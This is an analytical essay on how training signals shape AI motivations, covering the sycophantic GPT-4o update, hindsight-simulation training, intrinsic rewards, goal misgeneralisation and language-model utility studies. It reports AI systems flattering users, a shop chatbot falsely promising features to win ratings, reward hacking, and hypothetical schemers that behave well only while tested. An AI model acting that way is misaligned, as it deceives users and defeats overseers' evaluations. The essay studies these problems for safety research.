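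OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, and one update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The company thought that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-down is often informative, since it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreement.

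OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. The new model did well on the company's standard evaluations, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. The company completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen enough to change the model's instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

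The user trial was a weak safeguard because it relied on much the same measure as the training. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do well both in training and in a trial that counts thumbs-up. The expert testers provided the only evidence that didn't depend on what users liked at the time. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases on the basis of judgements like those testers', even when the numbers look good.

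In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This diagnosis is plausible, but OpenAI called its later account an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update combined several changes, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from those ratings.

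### Judging advice after its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of immediate feedback in a controlled setting. A rater who judges advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the assistant's own words influence that prediction. An assistant can therefore earn a better rating by making the user too optimistic. The proposed remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, has another model simulate what the user does next and what happens as a result. The rater sees the simulated result before judging.

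In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers in an online shop. It had access to the features and prices of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing got a utility of 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product got −1. For a suitable product, the utility was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best purchase scored 1.

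The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, on 10,000 comparisons per task. A larger model played both the customer and the rater. One version of Llama-2-7b trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. Training with hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18. In one case, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three available televisions had. The model trained on immediate feedback replied that two of them had it, while the model trained with hindsight replied that none did.

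Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8b. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirements. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
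| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the better model. The first rating correlated significantly with true utility among people who used the model trained with hindsight, but not among those who used the model trained to raise immediate ratings, as Goodhart's law would predict.

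The human results are stronger evidence for the method than the simulated ones, but they cover only ten shopping scenarios, with answers the models had generated in advance. The consequences were also simple. Whether a television has 8K resolution is settled before the customer buys it, so the "future" that the rater saw was a hidden fact about the present. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events would need a more elaborate simulation.

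Liang and colleagues also prove that as the rater sees further ahead, the ratings approach those of someone who could see the whole future. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, events after the fiftieth step can change the comparison between two results by at most about 0.05. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in the simulation, but they argue that such mistakes matter less than a misled rater, because the assistant's words can't influence the mistakes. In one test, utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the assistant's own, smaller model ran the simulation less accurately.

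Hindsight makes it harder for an agent to gain from a false promise. This advice seems to conflict with Farquhar and colleagues' warning that an overseer's approval must not depend on what happens after the agent acts, but their method guards against a different trick, in which the agent gains by manipulating the result. In the shop, a false promise was the main danger because the chatbot couldn't alter the television.

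To get a higher rating, a tutoring system could both overstate a student's progress and drill the student for whatever test the rater will see. Showing the rater a simulated exam result would help them detect the overstatement but not the drilling. A simulation of the student's career would help with both only if it accounted for how the student had been taught.

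## What trained systems come to value

Designers usually use a proxy because they can't measure what they want in time. But even when they can measure the real goal perfectly, they may get better results by giving the agent a different goal. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* with simulated animals that had to learn where to find food.

### Rewarding an animal for drinking

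Singh and his co-authors distinguished an agent's reward from its fitness. Fitness is a score for the agent's whole history, and it represents what the designer, or evolution, is selecting for. They defined the optimal reward function as the one that produces the highest average fitness across a range of environments, given how the agent learns. Under this definition, reward need not resemble fitness.

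In their first experiment, each agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one step, which added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink there was a 10% chance at each step that thirst would return. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions based on hunger and thirst. This was the best:

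| Agent's condition | Fitness per step | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent received 0.04 more reward per step when it wasn't thirsty, even though water was only a means to eating. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst in a hungry agent. But the penalty had to be about the right size, because an agent that was rewarded too much for avoiding thirst didn't eat often enough, like the agent that got stuck one step before its goal.

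In a second experiment, the food was in two boxes, and the agent had to open a box and eat at once, before the food escaped. In one version, food appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did before then could add to its fitness. The best reward function gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes before food appeared and could eat as soon as it did. Agents with a fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

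Potential-based shaping would not have had the same effect. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer paper on the same idea by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, points out that the influence of a shaping bonus fades as the agent learns. During the 10,000 steps without food, an agent with such a bonus could learn that the boxes were worthless and stop opening them.

### When a different goal helps

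An agent benefits from a goal unlike its designer's because the agent is limited in some way. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) varied one such limit, how many steps ahead an agent could plan. Their agent was a bird in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another.

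The bird sometimes had to plan up to eight steps ahead to find a route to the worm. A bird that could not plan that far often found no reward within reach and moved at random. The researchers added a reward for actions the bird had not taken recently, which made it search the corridors systematically. In some cases, a bird with this reward did at least as well as one that could plan two steps further ahead but was rewarded only for eating. Once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, the extra reward no longer helped.

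In a harder version, the bird couldn't see the worm until it reached the same square. Singh and his co-authors report how many worms the bird ate in 10,000 steps:

| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus a much larger weight on novelty | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did worse than a bird with no goal. It expected to find worms where it had found them before, so it got stuck. A better memory would have solved this problem more directly than a reward for novelty. In longer runs, Sorg and colleagues found that the novelty-seeking bird ate about 745 worms per 10,000 steps, while a bird that kept track of where it had already looked ate about 1,150.

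These results are consistent with the shaping theorem, which guarantees that the best policy stays the same. The birds with poor foresight or memory could not follow the best policy for the designer's reward, so preserving that policy did little to help them. Sorg and his co-authors conjecture that an agent without such limits would never need a goal different from its designer's.

### The taste for sugar

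The human taste for sweetness is a familiar parallel from evolution. Sweetness was once a fairly reliable sign of energy-rich food, and people who like sweet things don't have to work out how calories affect their chances of having children. They still like sweetness when they know that a drink contains no sugar.

Yudkowsky's point that an agent devoted to spreading its genes wouldn't need a separate desire for food applies only if the agent understands enough about cause and effect. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, argue that if people fully understood the causal structure of the world, wanting only to have as many descendants as possible would serve evolution better than also valuing food and sex. Without that understanding, it helps to value intermediate steps such as food and sex too.

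Singh and his co-authors extend this to every reward that animals are born with. Sex is more directly connected to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it. They therefore see the difference between doing something for its own sake and doing it for a specific reward as one of degree. But their claim is about how rewards arise. Play is still an end for a child who plays for the sake of playing, whatever evolutionary advantage it once brought.

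The researchers also searched directly for the best reward functions, so their experiments don't show which rewards evolution would find. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) instead let rewards evolve in a simulated population with births and deaths. Rewards for less important foods were less stable than those for normal food, so some of an animal's tastes may be accidents rather than good proxies.

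### Telling a means from an end

Psychologists separate acquired means from built-in ends by testing whether something stays rewarding when it isn't paired with another reward. A signal that regularly comes before food can become rewarding in itself, but it loses this effect if food stops following it. The chance to explore stays rewarding without such pairing. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

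The same test could apply to a tutoring system that works hard to get students through an exam. Suppose the exam changes so that passing no longer depends on competence, and the system finds out. It should lose interest in passes if it wanted them only as a means to competence.

The test works only if the system can learn or reason about the change. Many agents choose plans using a learned value function instead of the reward. *Reward Function Design*, an online guide, explains that training makes the two agree in familiar situations, but they can differ in others. If learning has stopped by then, the agent will keep pursuing a means that no longer leads to reward, and an observer could easily mistake that means for an end.

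The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent tended to run past it to the end of the level. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. The behaviour doesn't show whether the agent valued reaching the end for its own sake or had an outdated estimate that places further right led to reward.

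### The behavioural selection model

For an agent that only plays CoinRun, the difference hardly matters. It matters more for a system that can reason about its own training, and CoinRun provides little guidance there. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model asks which motives would lead a system to behave in ways that cause training to preserve those motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, describes three answers:

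- **Fitness-seekers** want to be selected, or want something closely tied to selection, such as reward, for its own sake.
- **Schemers** want to be selected as a means, because influence after training would help them achieve some other long-term goal.
- **Kludges** want a collection of proxies for their own sake, such as flattering the user or passing particular tests.

If one way of behaving scores best in training, ideal versions of a kludge, a fitness-seeker and a schemer will all behave that way. A company that trained a tutoring system on exam results would see high results in each case. The differences might appear only when a school without exams used the system. A kludge that valued drilling would keep drilling, a fitness-seeker would look for whatever the school measured, and a schemer would do whatever served its other goal.

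The post applies this to reward hacking. A system that exploits flaws in its reward because it wants reward may find new ways to get reward, including manipulating people, as it becomes more capable. A kludge has habits suited to its training and is less likely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently. A developer can't determine which kind of system it has by counting instances of reward hacking.

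This improves on the CoinRun account because it explains why good behaviour in training is consistent with more than one motive. But the model only identifies candidate motives, without showing which is most likely. The follow-up post acknowledges that it leaves out how a system's motives might change when it reflects on them, which could be the main influence. It also predicts that motives will evolve after training as AI systems gain better memory and communicate more with each other, much as culture has shaped human motives.

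Testing the system in an unfamiliar situation can also fail because a schemer that recognises the test can behave like a well-intentioned system until the test is over. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* warns more generally that training may improve a model's results on safety evaluations without changing its motivations. It calls for evidence that can distinguish between competing explanations of a model's behaviour.

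### Asking language models what they prefer

Another method is to ask a model what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which outcome each model would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and varied the order of the options.

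They then gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities and chose the curves that best predicted the answers. If one outcome's average utility is higher than another's by one standard deviation of the difference between their utilities, it should be chosen 84% of the time. The curves fit the answers of larger language models better. In the largest models, preferences among three outcomes were circular less than 1% of the time.

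To test whether models valued some outcomes as means, Mazeika and his co-authors wrote 20 two-step processes. Each had two starting states, two final states, and a probability of getting from each starting state to each final state. They looked for rewards at the final states that would explain a model's utilities for all four states. For example, suppose hard work leads to a promotion 70% of the time and coasting does so 20% of the time. If a promotion has a utility of 1 and no promotion has a utility of 0, hard work should have a utility of 0.7 and coasting 0.2.

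The researchers called the mismatch between a model's actual utilities and the closest such pattern "instrumentality loss". It fell substantially as models got larger. It was much higher when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as a lower chance of promotion for people who work hard, so the good fit with realistic probabilities was not automatic. In the example, swapping the two probabilities would give predicted utilities of 0.2 for hard work and 0.7 for coasting, each wrong by 0.5.

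This is evidence that larger models' answers reflect how one thing leads to another, but weaker evidence that the models value hard work only as a means. A model that had learned a fixed score of 0.7 for hard work from human writing would give the same answers as one that worked out the score from the chance of promotion. Alice's choice of vegetables was ambiguous in the same way, because she could have chosen them for taste or for health.

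The unrealistic probabilities don't settle whether the model values hard work as a means, because Mazeika and colleagues seem to have changed them only in their own calculation. A better test would be to tell the model that hard work makes promotion less likely at a particular company, then ask again. If the model valued hard work as a means, the utility it assigns to hard work should drop to match the new probability, and the loss should stay low. If the utility stayed at 0.7, the model would be repeating a fixed score.

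### Discounting and deadlines

Mazeika and his co-authors also offered models a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of one to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the delayed sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential one fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbolic fit improved with model size.

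The main analysis excluded models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve. That is reasonable, since there was no curve to fit, but it means the result applies only to models that were already consistent in this respect.

They also concluded that hyperbolic discounting implies considerable weight on the future, but the shape of the discount curve alone doesn't establish this. If value falls to 1/(1 + kn) after n months, then for a model with k = 1, a reward a year away is worth only a thirteenth of its immediate value.

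Hyperbolic discounting is also hard to reconcile with the claim that these models have coherent values, because a model that acted on such preferences could abandon its plans when the time came to carry them out, as Pitis's procrastinating agent does. The models may discount this way because they combine the preferences of people with different discount rates, as Jackson and Yariv's group does.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models were more patient than people. On a standard questionnaire, the models' discount rate k was below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, $100 in 100 days is worth at least $67 today to a model and about $43 to a person. But asking for step-by-step reasoning made one small model less patient and a somewhat larger one more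 patient, so patience doesn't look like a fixed trait.

The same researchers tested whether models could choose a means that would work in time. Their 960 investment prompts offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When the investor's deadline was between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time.

When the prompt set a deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the small model studied most closely, chose the payment that would come too late in 47–53% of cases. Its choice depended on the position of the options, and the size of the reward made almost no difference. Without a deadline, its preference stayed stable when the options swapped places. A model with a consistent preference about time therefore can't necessarily use that preference to choose a means.

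This result also raises a question about *Utility Engineering*, in which Mazeika and colleagues treated a model as indifferent between two options if it always picked whichever came first. This made the utilities fit better, but by that rule Qwen would count as indifferent between $20,000 before the deadline and nothing before it. It seems more likely that Qwen failed to connect the deadline with the choice.

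Several frontier models among the 30 compared, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose correctly 95–100% of the time. This supports Mazeika and colleagues' finding that means-end reasoning improves with capability. But the smaller Claude models got their high scores with a simple rule that failed at longer horizons, so even a nearly perfect score may not mean that a model compared the deadline with the payment date.

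### Whether the answers guide behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues found that a model's utilities stayed much the same when they reworded or translated the questions, or preceded them with long software logs. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. They asked five models to make choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared those choices with ones made outside any task.

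The ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. *Utility Engineering* had reported that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. A 2.47-fold change would move that ten to about four or about 25. Working out the best means to an end requires these rates as well as a ranking, because the value of a risky step depends on how much better one outcome is than another.

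Consistency also depends on the kind of answer a model is asked to give. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for various things. If someone would pay $50 for one item and $30 for another, they should pay $20 to exchange the second for the first. The models' estimates departed from this pattern enough that no single utility function could represent them faithfully. The estimates concerned a person's preferences, not the model's own, but a designer might well use them to set a system's goals.

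The most direct test is whether a model will work for an outcome its answers favor. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the pairwise questions with seven newer models and found that the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome a win would fund.

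| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do well or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could have written better essays, and the last suggests they didn't simply ignore what the sponsor would fund. If a model had wanted the high-ranked outcome as an end, writing a better essay would have been an obvious means to it.

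A defender of *Utility Engineering* could reply that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, or that training has taught them to do good work whatever the prize. Some evidence also connects preferences with behaviour. In *Utility Engineering*, the largest models chose their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Zhou and Ackerman cite other work in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused. But giving advice and choosing a painting are close to stating a preference, unlike writing a better essay for the sake of a prize.

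*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' choices between uncertain actions described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. Even the inferred preferences wouldn't separate ends from means unless researchers changed what the outcomes lead to. For now, the stated preferences are better evidence that models answer consistently than that they have terminal values. Evidence for terminal values would need to show that a model keeps pursuing an outcome after learning that the outcome no longer brings its usual benefits, and that the model gives up the means to that outcome once they stop working.
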